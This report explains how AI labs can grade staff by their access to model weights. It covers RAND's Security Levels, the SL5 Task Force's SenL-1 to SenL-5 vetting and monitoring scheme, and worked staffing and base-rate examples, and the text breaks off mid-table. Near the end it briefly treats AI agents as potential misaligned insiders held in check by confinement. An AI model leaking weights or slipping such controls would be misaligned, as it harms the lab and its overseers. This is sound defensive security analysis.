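# Personnel Sensitivity Levels at AI Labs: Classifying Staff by Access to Model Weights and Scaling Monitoring to Match

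## Why labs sort jobs by access to model weights

An AI lab can grade its jobs by how much harm the person in each one could do. A recruiter's job gets a low grade, and a job copying the strongest model between data centers gets the highest. The lab then uses the grade to decide how thoroughly to check the person's background, what to ask them to sign, which rooms and systems to let them into, and how closely to monitor their work. US federal agencies already grade their positions this way. At AI labs, the grade depends mostly on how much access the job gives someone to the model weights.

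Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. They encode what the model can do, and anyone who copies them can run it. The largest models' weights fill terabytes, which makes them harder to smuggle out, but they are still only files. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organization RAND explained why a thief would want them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost and needs only the computing power to run the copy, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Both models are old now, but running a stolen copy of their successors would also cost far less than training one.

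A lab also can't control how a stolen copy of its model is used. While the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can block dangerous requests and suspend the accounts that make them. It can't do either with a copy on somebody else's machines, and it can't get the copy back. RAND counted one case, or two on a looser reading, in which a model then near the front of the field had leaked and nobody could undo it.

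Many of a lab's defenses are meant to keep out strangers, but an insider, meaning anyone with authorized access (such as an employee, contractor or supplier), already has a badge and password. An outsider has to find the weights, break into the network and gain access to an account that can read them. An insider may already have such an account and only need to get the data out. Encrypting the stored files does little to stop this, because the system decrypts them for authorized users. Insiders can also cause harm without intending to. The definition of insider risk in Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* covers people who use their access "wittingly or unwittingly" to damage US security.

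Loyalty is a limited safeguard because recruiters can lie about who they are. RAND points out that a foreign intelligence service can pose as a group that wants AI companies to be more open, or one that wants AI to slow down, depending on what the employee already believes. RAND's experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

### Labels, permissions and positions

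People easily confuse grading jobs with two other practices, classifying information and granting permissions.

Classifying information means giving data a label that stays the same no matter who reads the data. The *SEC540 Data Classification Standard* from VITA, Virginia's state IT agency, treats identifying the type of data and rating its sensitivity as separate steps.

Permissions are computer settings that determine which files an account can open, change or run. The usual rule, called least privilege, is to give each account only the access its owner's work requires. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of protections for AI systems, has separate entries for permissions based on a user's role and limits based on a person's clearance level.

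Position designation rates a job by how much damage its holder could do through misconduct, given the job's duties. This rating determines how deeply the organization investigates whoever fills the job. A widely used catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a control for assigning a risk designation to every position. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of controls for AI labs, adopts this control and adapts it to model weights.

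An engineer who maintains the training cluster, the thousands of linked processors on which a lab trains its models, looks harmless if the lab judges her by the labels on the information she handles. She works with hardware tickets and configuration notes, which carry the lab's ordinary internal label, and she is not on the list of people who may read the weights.

An engineer who repairs a lab's machines has some of the most dangerous permissions in the company. She needs administrator rights to repair a machine, and an administrator can usually read everything on it unless special hardware keeps the contents encrypted even from administrators. She can often also change who else has access.

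Her position designation could depend on whether her manager rates the job by its title or its duties. The title "infrastructure engineer" might place her with the staff who maintain the office Wi-Fi, while her actual duties would put the job near the top. RAND's approach supports the higher rating because it counts work on any code or configuration files that affect the system's security as a sensitive interaction, along with direct access to the weights.

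A job can also be rated higher than its standing access rights suggest. A careful lab might rate her job near the top and vet her accordingly, but give her access only for a few hours when something breaks.

### What a lab can attach to a tier

Most obviously, a job's tier can determine how deeply the lab vets the person who holds it, from a check of public records to interviews with the person and people who know them. Everyone signs a nondisclosure agreement, but people closer to the weights may also have to report foreign contacts or accept limits on second jobs. The tier can also determine which rooms a person may enter without an escort, which system permissions they are eligible to hold, and how closely the lab monitors them.

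"Monitoring" can mean two things here. Continuous vetting means automated checks of outside records, such as arrests or debts, between full rescreenings. Activity monitoring means recording and reviewing what a person does on the employer's systems and premises. Thiergart and colleagues use "continuous monitoring" for both. For the lowest tiers, it starts with periodic criminal checks, which look at a person's life outside work, and auditing of their accounts at work.

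Background checks and system monitoring also catch different people. An employee in financial trouble may turn up in court records before doing anything wrong at work. Someone who decides on principle to publish the weights can have a spotless record and will show up only in the system logs, if at all. Some warning signs appear in neither. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data out, in which people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases. That is a good reason to make it easy to report a colleague, but in most cases, as far as the study could tell, nobody had noticed anything.

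### RAND's 2024 report and its Security Levels

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which draws on interviews with 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at frontier labs and two specialists in insider threats. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and reports that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. The methods range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to tampering with hardware and seizing the data center by military force. One category, human intelligence, covers bribing, persuading or extorting an employee, training a candidate to get hired, gaining leverage over the company through investments or grants, and getting access with the cooperation of its executives.

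RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by skill, time and money, and defined five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, by which class of attacker a system can withstand. The attacker column below comes from these definitions, as reprinted in RAND's follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026). The levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL4 also does everything listed for SL1 to SL3.

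| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | What RAND recommends on staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Regular training and mock phishing attacks; access only for relevant employees, which includes the whole relevant development team |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Background checks for everyone; extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights or sensitive systems; caps on how many people have access |
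| SL4 | A hundred specialists with a state's resources, a year and up to $10 million | One insider program for everyone on the internal network and a stricter one for people with direct access to weights; occasional integrity tests |
| SL5 | A thousand specialists with a state's resources, several years and up to $1 billion | Nobody works with the system alone, however trusted; physical protection for people who handle sensitive material |

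RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 includes them and is the first level with any real sorting of staff, with a background check for everyone and repeated screening for some. SL4 makes the split formal, with a stricter program that RAND models on the US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who work with nuclear weapons.

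Under the SL3 caps, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may copy them.

The number of people with access matters even when the technology works. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might get a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output. At that rate, one person would need more than eighty years to steal a one-terabyte model. But a compressed copy may work nearly as well as the original, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself, so RAND advises labs to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller. One person could steal that much in about eight years, while fifty people with the same quota, or a hacker who took over fifty such accounts, could do it in two months.

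RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how low the caps should go. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access to roughly the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND writes that it looked for reasonable compromises where its experts conflicted, so the caps of 100, 50 and 20 are probably compromises rather than measured thresholds.

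Several groups have built on the report since. The SL5 Task Force was founded in March 2025 to work out what SL5, the top level, would require in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that houses it, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. In March 2026 the task force published the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which sorts positions into five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. These levels rate jobs, whereas SL ratings apply to an organization's defenses. According to MATS, a research training program, the task force is now prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, has proposed a national effort to reach SL5 that includes personnel security.

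Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the framework from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. They listed 44 attack vectors and renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from the new ones.

### Why not treat everyone alike?

The first reason not to vet and watch every employee to the highest standard is that most of them could not steal the weights if they tried. If a lab kept to RAND's caps and no person held two kinds of access, at most 170 people would have access to the weights in any of the three ways. In a company of 3,000, that is under 6 percent. Some other staff, like the cluster engineer, would need close attention for different reasons.

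The highest standard is also hard for staff to live under. For the top two levels of insider security, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list reviews of employees' publications, social media policies, strict rules on foreign travel, mandatory reporting of relationships, searches on leaving the workspace and, at the top level, living quarters on site. Imposing even half of these measures on payroll staff would lose a lot of goodwill and protect very little. The most controversial measures among RAND's experts were those at SL4 and SL5 that they expected to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. Tiers let a lab confine such measures to the people whose access might justify them. They also help reviewers, who can read a hundred people's logs with some care but not three thousand.

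All of this assumes that the valuable thing sits in a few places. That can be true of weights, which a lab can keep on a small number of servers, but not of know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the conflict between security and productivity to be worse for insights than for weights, since someone can pass on an insight in a short conversation. A lab that graded jobs by access to weights alone would give a low tier to a researcher who has never opened a weight file but could explain how to train the next model.

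Even for weights, a job's tier can be wrong, because it reflects what the lab believed when it rated the job, and access changes faster than ratings do. RAND warns that a lab's network may hold several untracked copies of the weights, for instance because researchers copied them to another server to work on them. Anyone who can read files on that server can then read the weights, whatever their tier. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) routinely gives its users full access to the weights. AI tools add a newer route to access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show people material they aren't authorized to see.

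Thiergart and colleagues recommend that labs review each designation once a year and whenever duties or access change significantly. The second kind of review happens only if somebody reports the change. Suppose the cluster engineer's job was given the low rating, and she got her administrator rights during an outage in February. If nobody revokes them, she could keep them until the next annual review while still in a tier meant for office staff.

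At SL3, RAND recommends that no one hold permanent access, so that rights lapse unless someone renews them, and that researchers be barred from making extra copies of the weights. A lab could go further and tie tiers to live permissions, so that the system blocks any right above a person's tier until they have been vetted for it. But a broken cluster may need fixing before vetting is finished, so Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access in the meantime, provided the lab adds other controls to make up for the missing checks.

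## The SL5 Task Force's five levels: how each position is classified and vetted

The SL5 Task Force's five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, are the most developed public scheme for grading jobs at an AI lab. They cover everyone in the company, from staff with an ordinary office account to the weight custodians, the few people who take part in operations on the weights. The scheme is part of the SL5 standard, a draft set of controls the task force published in March 2026.

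The standard came out of about nine months of workshops and research. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) describes a core team of engineers and strategists, a technical track of 100 people, and an executive track of AI industry security leaders who steer the work. The technical track includes security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and companies that rent out data center space. MATS says people from the US intelligence community also took part. The Institute for Security and Technology counts about 50 participants across both tracks, which is probably an older figure.

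The standard has six named authors. Going by their job titles, two lead the network and machine security teams and none specializes in personnel, though the task force has a personnel working group. They number the draft 0.1 and expect to change it considerably. They want a lab to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. That takes personnel preparation too, because a lab that has never interviewed references can't vet thirty custodians in its first week.

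Most of the detail is in a separate document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework*, which the task force dates to November 2025. The standard gives only outlines and refers readers to the framework for the full tier definitions, vetting procedures, edge cases and adjudication criteria (the rules for deciding whether something in a person's past should keep them out of a job). The framework may therefore answer questions that the standard leaves open.

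### PS-2: giving every position a level

PS-2, the position designation control in the NIST catalog, requires a rating for every position and screening criteria for whoever fills it. The task force specifies the five levels and the yearly review.

Under the federal system that NIST describes, an agency rates a job on two scales. The risk level reflects how much misconduct could damage the agency's own work, and the sensitivity level reflects how much it could harm national security. The task force uses a single scale, based on a position's access to security-critical infrastructure and to covered models, which are the models a lab has designated as needing SL5 protection.

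The standard has no rule for combining the two kinds of access. For example, an administrator might control the badge system for the whole data center but be unable to open any model files. The sensible reading is that the higher of her two scores counts, since she could let a thief into the data center. Averaging the scores would put her in the middle levels, without the interviews or stricter agreements required at the top.

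When a lab adds a model to its list of covered models, the levels can also change, because everyone who can access that model's weights may need a higher one. Some of them will have had access for months while the model was training. A careful lab would therefore decide whether the model is covered before training starts, based on the capabilities it expects the model to have.

The standard describes access for only the lowest and highest levels. SenL-1 is baseline corporate access, and SenL-5 is for "compartmented weight custodian roles", in which each custodian sees only a walled-off part of the work. For the three levels in between, the standard refers readers to the detailed definitions in the framework document.

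An undated forum comment by luiscosio, apparently the co-author Luis Cosio, describes SenL slightly differently, as a set of labels for a lab's assets, such as weights, training data and evaluation sets, with access and logging rules for each label. Both accounts could be right if a lab labeled its assets first and then rated each position by the most sensitive asset its holder can access. However, the standard contains no such rule, and a forum comment is weak evidence for one.

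### PS-3: vetting and rescreening

In the March draft, people at every level fill in a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the long questionnaire the US government gives to people who need a security clearance. It asks about past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal history. The private version is modeled on it, but a lab can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use.

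At SenL-4 and SenL-5, the lab also interviews the person and people who know them, to judge character and reliability. This is the only difference in vetting depth that the standard describes, so according to its text alone, a recruiter at SenL-1 and a researcher at SenL-3 fill in the same form and go through the same process. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* mentions "baseline checks" at SenL-1, so perhaps the lab verifies fewer of the recruiter's answers, but the overview doesn't define the baseline.

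Giving the form to everyone is hard to defend. Payroll clerks would have to tell their employer about their debts and relatives abroad, even though their job gives them no access to the weights. The lab would also hold a file of personal weaknesses on its entire staff, which a foreign recruiter would want. Hackers stole millions of such records from the US Office of Personnel Management in a breach that became public in 2015. A short form for the lower levels would avoid most of these problems.

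The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The interval shortens as the level rises, but the standard gives no figures for the levels in between and no reason for either number. Over ten years, a recruiter would be rescreened six times and a weight custodian nine times, which is a small difference for a scheme meant to concentrate effort on the people who could do the most harm.

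Other schemes use very different intervals. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for people with access to weights, and it does so at SL3, two levels below the one this standard is for. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a lab at SL5 should be doing at least that much, yet the task force lets custodians go more than twice as long between screenings. Neither RAND nor the task force spells out what a repeat check contains, so they may mean different things by screening. By contrast, DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), guidance from the Pentagon agency that vets defense contractors, ends periodic reinvestigations of contractor staff in national security positions. These staff submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their level.

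Under PS-3, a lab rescreens people at set intervals, and also when they move to a job with a higher level or when continuous monitoring turns up something worrying. If that monitoring works well, the exact interval matters less, and the levels differ mainly in how closely the lab watches people from day to day.

### PS-6: what people agree to

The differences between levels are clearer in PS-6, which covers access agreements. Everyone signs a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledges that the lab monitors them. SenL-3 adds a duty to report foreign contacts and restrictions on outside jobs. At SenL-4, people also give notice of travel and acknowledge dual authorization, the technical rule that certain operations require approval from two authorized people. Custodians at SenL-5 accept role-specific protocols and restrictions on what they do after leaving.

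The lab reviews the agreements once a year. People sign again when their level changes, after a rescreening, when the text changes, or annually.

The following table puts the three controls together as they stood in March 2026. Each level keeps the obligations of the levels below it.

| Level | Access | Vetting | Rescreening | Added obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access | Private SF-86 | Every 18 months | Nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
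| SenL-2 | Defined in the framework document | Private SF-86 | Between 13 and 18 months | None beyond SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Defined in the framework document | Private SF-86 | Between 13 and 18 months | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Defined in the framework document; no entry to Red Zones without an escort | Private SF-86 and interviews | Between 13 and 18 months | Travel notification; acknowledgment of dual authorization |
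| SenL-5 | Weight custodian roles | Private SF-86 and interviews | Every 13 months | Custodian protocols; restrictions after leaving |

The standard gives less detail on SenL-2 than on any other level. It distinguishes SenL-2 from SenL-1 only by rank, so a lab has to consult the framework document to learn how the two differ.

The obligations also need definitions before anyone can follow them. Consider a researcher who calls family in Taiwan every weekend. If staff like her have to report every call, the security team will get more reports than it can review. If they have to report only "significant" contacts, the standard needs to define "significant". The standard also doesn't specify how long restrictions last after a custodian leaves, or whether they limit where the person can work or only what they can disclose.

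The biggest gap in the standard is adjudication, which it leaves to the framework document. If the form and interviews reveal that a candidate for SenL-5 owes $80,000 and has a brother who works for a foreign ministry, the standard alone doesn't settle whether that candidate gets the job. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests that for the most sensitive roles, labs could adapt the government's adjudicative guidelines, which weigh factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. Under such guidelines, the debt and the brother would each call for a closer look, and the decision would depend on the details.

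### The June 2026 revision

The SL5 Task Force has since rewritten PS-3 in a working copy of the standard, which lists its latest update as June 4, 2026 and is still numbered version 0.1. *Personnel Screening*, the PS-3 page of that copy, keeps the same rescreening intervals but replaces the Private SF-86 and the interviews with two routes to vetting people.

In a formal partnership with the government, federal investigators would check people's backgrounds and federal adjudicators would decide who passes. The task force considers this the stronger route, but it needs the government's participation and perhaps a new law. A lab can instead run the SenL scheme without the government, though the task force notes that SenL would benefit greatly if the government shared information.

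In March, the task force treated government involvement as something a lab might have to pursue if private vetting fell short. By June, it named government involvement as one of two routes and described vetting at the highest tiers as "an active area of research". This position is more modest than the March text suggested, and it fits the task force's *Open Questions*, which lists whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5 as unresolved.

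The interviews may still be part of the vetting, since the architecture overview in the same working copy includes them at SenL-4 and SenL-5. Most likely the task force shortened PS-3 and left the details to the framework document, but it could also have updated one page and not the other. Either way, the revised PS-3 requires a lab to vet people in proportion to their access but doesn't specify what the vetting consists of.

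The choice of route also changes the timetable, because government reinvestigation rules apply under a partnership. If those are the rules for defense contractors, a custodian would update the questionnaire every five years, with continuous vetting in between. Under SenL, the same custodian would be rescreened every 13 months. The partnership could therefore have the longer interval even though the task force considers it stronger, which suggests that investigators' access to information matters more than the frequency of their checks.

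A lab might be able to use different routes for different staff. It could ask the government to vet its custodians and run SenL for the rest of the company, which would keep the number of federal investigations small. The revised text neither proposes nor rules out this mix. Government help may be available. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 directed defense, energy and intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on securing the most advanced models, and it listed personnel vetting among the kinds of help they might offer.

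### An invented lab

A hypothetical lab of 3,000 people might have 1,800 at SenL-1, 700 at SenL-2, 350 at SenL-3, 120 at SenL-4 and 30 at SenL-5. The top two levels together would make up 5 percent of the company.

Before the scheme can start, the lab has to interview those 150 people and their references, which comes to 600 interviews if each person gives three references. After that, rescreening every 18 months means 1,200 checks a year at SenL-1, while the 30 custodians need about 28 a year. The standard gives no exact interval for the middle levels, but any intervals between 13 and 18 months would bring the lab's total to between 2,000 and 2,300 rescreenings a year, more than half of them at the lowest level.

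Moving SenL-1 to a five-year cycle would cut its checks to 360 a year. The staff who ran the other 840 could spend that time on the 150 employees whose access is dangerous. Checks at the top levels are slower because they may involve interviews, so staff would complete fewer than 840 of them, but this still looks like a better use of their time.

The next table places eleven jobs in this lab. The placements are an illustration and don't come from the task force.

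| Job | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | SenL-1 | Works with email and candidate files and has no route to the weights |
| Product engineer | SenL-2 | Builds applications on a released model and sees only its output |
| Dangerous-capability tester | SenL-3 | Questions unreleased models about weapons or hacking |
| Pretraining researcher | SenL-3 | Writes training code, which others test and sign before it runs on the weights |
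| Data center technician | SenL-3 | Handles the machines that hold the weights, but only with an escort |
| Interpretability researcher | SenL-4 | Runs approved tools that read the weights directly |
| Cluster administrator | SenL-4 | Can change software and permissions on the researchers' machines |
| Insider-risk analyst | SenL-4 | Knows what sets off an alert and could ignore one |
| Chief executive | SenL-4 | Has no account on the weight systems but has power over everyone who does |
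| Key manager | SenL-5 | Holds part of the cryptographic keys that unlock the weights |
| Weight-transfer engineer | SenL-5 | Moves copies of the weights between sites |

Interpretability and pretraining researchers are on different levels because of where they run their code. The task force wants every system with direct access to covered weights to be in a Weight Enclave, an isolated part of the network that runs only tested and signed code. Interpretability tools have to run there because they read the weights. Training code runs there too, but a pretraining researcher can write and test it elsewhere on a small model, then hand it over. If the lab let her start jobs in the enclave herself, her position would belong at SenL-4.

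The cluster administrator's rating has some precedent. An undated list of positions by sensitivity level, apparently from the US medical research agency NIH, includes system administrators who can read and change a system whose users hold Level 5B or higher. Their rating depends on the most sensitive position among the users they serve. By that logic, an administrator whose machines serve SenL-4 researchers can't be below SenL-4, and one who runs the Weight Enclave should probably be at SenL-5. The list also groups locksmiths with lab chiefs and scientific directors, which makes sense for a scheme based on potential damage, since a locksmith can open every door in the building.

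The chief executive is harder to place. Read literally, PS-2 puts an executive with no access to covered models or security systems at SenL-1, the same level as recruiters. But an executive can replace the head of security, approve an exception or pressure a custodian to skip a step, and RAND lists access gained with executives' cooperation as one of the ways thieves get weights. SenL-4 involves interviews, reports of foreign contacts and notice of travel, which suit somebody who regularly meets foreign investors and officials. It would also be wise for someone else to decide whether the chief executive passes.

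At SL3, RAND would let at most 20 people copy the weights, which is fewer than the 30 custodians. The lab could still stay under the cap, because SenL-5 also includes people like the key manager, who protects the weights but doesn't need permission to copy them.

Just Security proposes three tiers of vetting for staff who aren't US persons. Most employees need only a check of their immigration status and of government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run tests for weapons or hacking abilities get a closer look at their foreign ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards get the most rigorous vetting. This mostly agrees with the placements above, except on safeguards. An engineer who maintains the filters that block dangerous requests may have no access to the weights, so a lab that looked only at weights would give that job a low level. But switching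 the filters off could give anyone with an account the model's full abilities, so a lab using SenL should count such filters as security-critical infrastructure.

### Researchers who carry the ideas

The pretraining researcher can't open the weights, but she is at SenL-3 because she may know how to train the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who learned a year's worth of new techniques could get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power.

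Such knowledge gets out easily. Experts in the study rated attacks that work through people, or that exploit weaknesses in a lab's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the best-funded states. Often the knowledge gets out without theft, when researchers let things slip in conference talks or casual conversation.

Moving every researcher up to SenL-5 wouldn't solve this. It would add people to the custodian tier who don't need to touch weights, and custodians' main safeguards, such as dual authorization, don't stop anyone from revealing what they know in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mostly on compartmentalization, limiting how many people know the whole recipe and how many machines hold it. Their framework makes this stricter from the second of its five levels up. At the top two levels, they also expect vetting to government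 standards, which may not be possible without the government's help.

They set separate targets for protecting weights and protecting insights. A lab might aim for the fourth level on weights and only the second on insights if it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. A lab could also give each job two ratings, one for what its holder can reach and one for what its holder knows. The pretraining researcher might be a 3 on access and a 5 on knowledge. A custodian who copies encrypted files without knowing how the model was trained might be a 5 on access and a 2 on knowledge. The interpretability researcher needs a fairly high rating on both, since the weights themselves can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

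Two ratings would also expose an oddity in PS-6. Its restrictions on staff after they leave start only at SenL-5, but a departing custodian loses access to the weights on the last day, while a departing researcher keeps what she knows. If a lab can lawfully impose such restrictions on anyone, it has at least as much reason to impose them on people who know how the models are made as on custodians.

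### Contractors and suppliers

Another control, SA-21, calls for the lab to screen external developers. The task force adds that these developers get Sensitivity Levels like everyone else. The task force pays particular attention to people with access to hardware development sites or critical components.

One example is an engineer at a chip company who writes firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its protections. She may never visit the lab or see its models, but most of the task force's other hardware defenses depend on firmware. Someone who tampered with it could switch off the barrier that keeps the rest of the machine from reading the weights in the chip's memory. Judged by the damage she could do, her job belongs near the top of the scale.

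She doesn't work for the lab, though, so the lab can't just give her a Private SF-86. It has to write the requirement into its contract with the chip company and largely trust the company to carry it out. NIST's notes on SA-21 suggest asking for a list of everyone authorized to work on the product, which at least lets the lab check that the screening happened. A large chip company with many customers might refuse. The standard also has a control that passes contract terms on to subcontractors, but the vetting gets harder to check with each step down the chain.

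SA-21 is about developers, so it doesn't obviously cover a cleaner, an agency security guard or someone who repairs the cooling system. The March draft includes only the requirements that take longest to prepare, and the task force plans to build the full standard on top of existing government rules for sensitive systems, which may cover ordinary contractors. Until the full standard is ready, a lab would do best to rate a contractor's position as it would rate an employee's in the same job, because a technician from an outside firm who replaces drives in the data center can do the same damage as one on the payroll.

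### Temporary and provisional access

Levels are assigned to jobs, so they don't suit short-term access needs. Suppose a training run keeps crashing and the pretraining researcher has to work inside the Weight Enclave for two weeks to find out why. PS-3 requires rescreening when a role change calls for a higher level, but two weeks of troubleshooting may not count as a role change. If it does, the crash will probably be fixed before the interviews are over. If it doesn't, the researcher can enter without being rescreened, and a researcher who gets temporary access every month effectively has permanent access.

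A lab can avoid the problem by having a SenL-4 colleague run the tests while the researcher reads the results. It could also vet a few troubleshooters for the enclave in advance and give them access only for the hours they need it. This group has to stay small. If 60 engineers take turns on call and any of them might have to enter the enclave at night, all 60 jobs belong at SenL-4, which is half of that tier in the invented lab.

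New employees raise a similar problem, because the lab wants them to start work before their vetting is complete. The standard leaves it to the framework document to define the compensating controls for provisional access. These could include an escort or read-only access to a limited set of files.

If a lab hires 60 people a year into SenL-3 and takes three months to vet each one, about 15 of them will be working on provisional access at any given time. A spy who has trained to pass the job interview might still fail the background investigation, and so has a strong reason to act before it is finished. An escort and limited files may be enough protection at SenL-3, but the safest rule at SenL-5 would be to allow no provisional access, even if a custodian's post stays empty for a while.

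### Staff from other countries

The task force lists screening standards for non-US citizens and for offices abroad as unresolved. A US lab can look up court and credit records for someone who has lived in Ohio since birth. The same sources may show almost nothing about someone who moved to the US two years ago, even if that person has a criminal record or unpaid debts in another country.

This affects a large share of the people the scheme most needs to assess. Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the US in 2023 had been born or educated abroad. It argues for judging them by their contacts and conduct, on the model of US arms export rules. Under those rules, nationality alone doesn't disqualify a person, but signs of risk include regular travel to certain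 countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and ongoing business or financial ties there. A lab could apply the same test to a US citizen with business partners abroad, whom a rule based on nationality would miss.

An employee without US status who passes every check in the SenL scheme might still be unable to keep working if export controls block their access to the lab's models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could have access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everybody, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

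### AI agents

AI agents may soon hold as much access as many employees. Apollo Research points out that authorized access makes insider risk possible and that organizations increasingly give AI models such access. It makes sense to rate an agent's access on the same scale as a person's, since an agent that can read a researcher's files can leak the same secrets. But agents can't be vetted the way people are, because they have no debts, references or foreign contacts to check, and a thousand copies of one model may all share the same flaw. The task force relies on confinement instead. Under its design, AI models run their experiments in closed-off environments outside the Weight Enclaves.

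## How monitoring rises with each level

A weight custodian under the SenL scheme goes 13 months between screenings, but can run into debt or meet a recruiter much sooner. Between screenings, the lab relies on monitoring, which the SL5 standard covers in PM-12, the control on insider threat programs.

At SenL-1 and SenL-2, PM-12 calls for periodic criminal-record checks and account auditing, which means checking each account's rights and how its owner has used them. At SenL-5, it calls for "intensive monitoring of compartmented system interactions", which means closely tracking what custodians do on walled-off systems. For SenL-3 and SenL-4, it specifies only that monitoring becomes more intensive as the level rises. Thiergart and colleagues leave the techniques, alert thresholds and differences between jurisdictions to the framework document.

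PM-12 is more specific about who runs the program, which brings together information security, personnel security, physical security, HR and legal. HR is included because some insider crimes follow a long period of visible trouble at work, such as repeated conflicts with colleagues. NIST warns that using HR records to look for these signs raises privacy concerns, so it wants lawyers involved.

When signs of risk appear, the program can suspend the person's access under AC-2(13), NIST's control on disabling the accounts of high-risk individuals. PM-12 doesn't specify how strong the signs must be.

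### Filling in the middle levels

The table below shows one way a lab could complete the scheme. Only the entries marked PM-12 come from the standard. The rest are illustrative and draw on established guidance on insider risk. DCSA's *Insider Threat*, written for defense contractors, includes user activity monitoring among its five principles for a program. NIST describes monitoring what individual employees do on their work computers. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), from a US association of intelligence agencies and contractors, advises having human analysts interpret automated alerts and decide how to respond. None of this guidance uses SenL levels, so the frequencies and triggers are guesses at sensible values.

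| Level | What the lab records | Who reviews it, and how often | What triggers a closer look | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Criminal records; account rights and use (PM-12) | Software compares rights with the job every night; an auditor samples accounts every quarter | A relevant arrest; rights the job doesn't need | A question to the manager; removal of the extra rights |
| SenL-2 | The same (PM-12), plus bulk downloads of internal code | The same software; an auditor every month | A download much larger than the job explains | An analyst asks the person and the manager about it |
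| SenL-3 | File access, commands and removable drives on work computers; reported foreign contacts | An analyst checks alerts daily, averaging ten minutes a week per person | Two unrelated warning signs, or a single serious one | An inquiry by security, HR and legal; suspension of only the access in question |
| SenL-4 | All of the above, plus every administrator command and every change to permissions or logging | An analyst reads each person's record for half an hour a week | Use of emergency rights without an emergency; an attempt to switch off logging | Same-day suspension of administrator rights; an inquiry within a week |
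| SenL-5 | Every action on compartmented systems (PM-12), every use of keys, every entry and exit | An analyst reads each record for two hours a week; a second analyst rechecks a sample | An operation with no matching request; an approval given within seconds | Immediate removal from custodian work on full pay; an inquiry; a second official must approve any return |

At every level, people who lose access should learn the reason and be able to appeal to somebody outside the security team. PM-12 doesn't mention appeals. It would also help to have different people handle alerts and inquiries, so that the analyst who raised an alert doesn't also judge the case. The UK's Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Personnel Reliability Framework* (2021) at least covers them in separate chapters, one on monitoring workers and another on investigations and discipline.

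### Most of the people flagged will be innocent

Suppose 3 of the 3,000 people in the hypothetical lab are malicious, and the lab's detector flags 90 percent of malicious people and 2 percent of innocent ones. On average, it flags 2.7 of the 3 malicious people and about 60 of the 2,997 innocent ones. About 4 percent of the roughly 63 people flagged are malicious.

Custodians are a more likely target for foreign intelligence services, so suppose 1 in 100 is malicious. With 30 custodians, the detector produces an average of 0.27 correct flags and 0.59 false ones per round, so 31 percent of the flags are correct. This improvement comes entirely from assuming that custodians are ten times as likely as other staff to be malicious. If they were as honest as other staff, only 4 percent of their flags would be correct, the same as for everyone else. They could even be more honest, since the lab vets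 them hardest.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on this assumption. The detector still catches 90 percent of insiders in every row.

| Share of people who are malicious | Flags that are right, with 2% false alarms | Flags that are right, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 8% |
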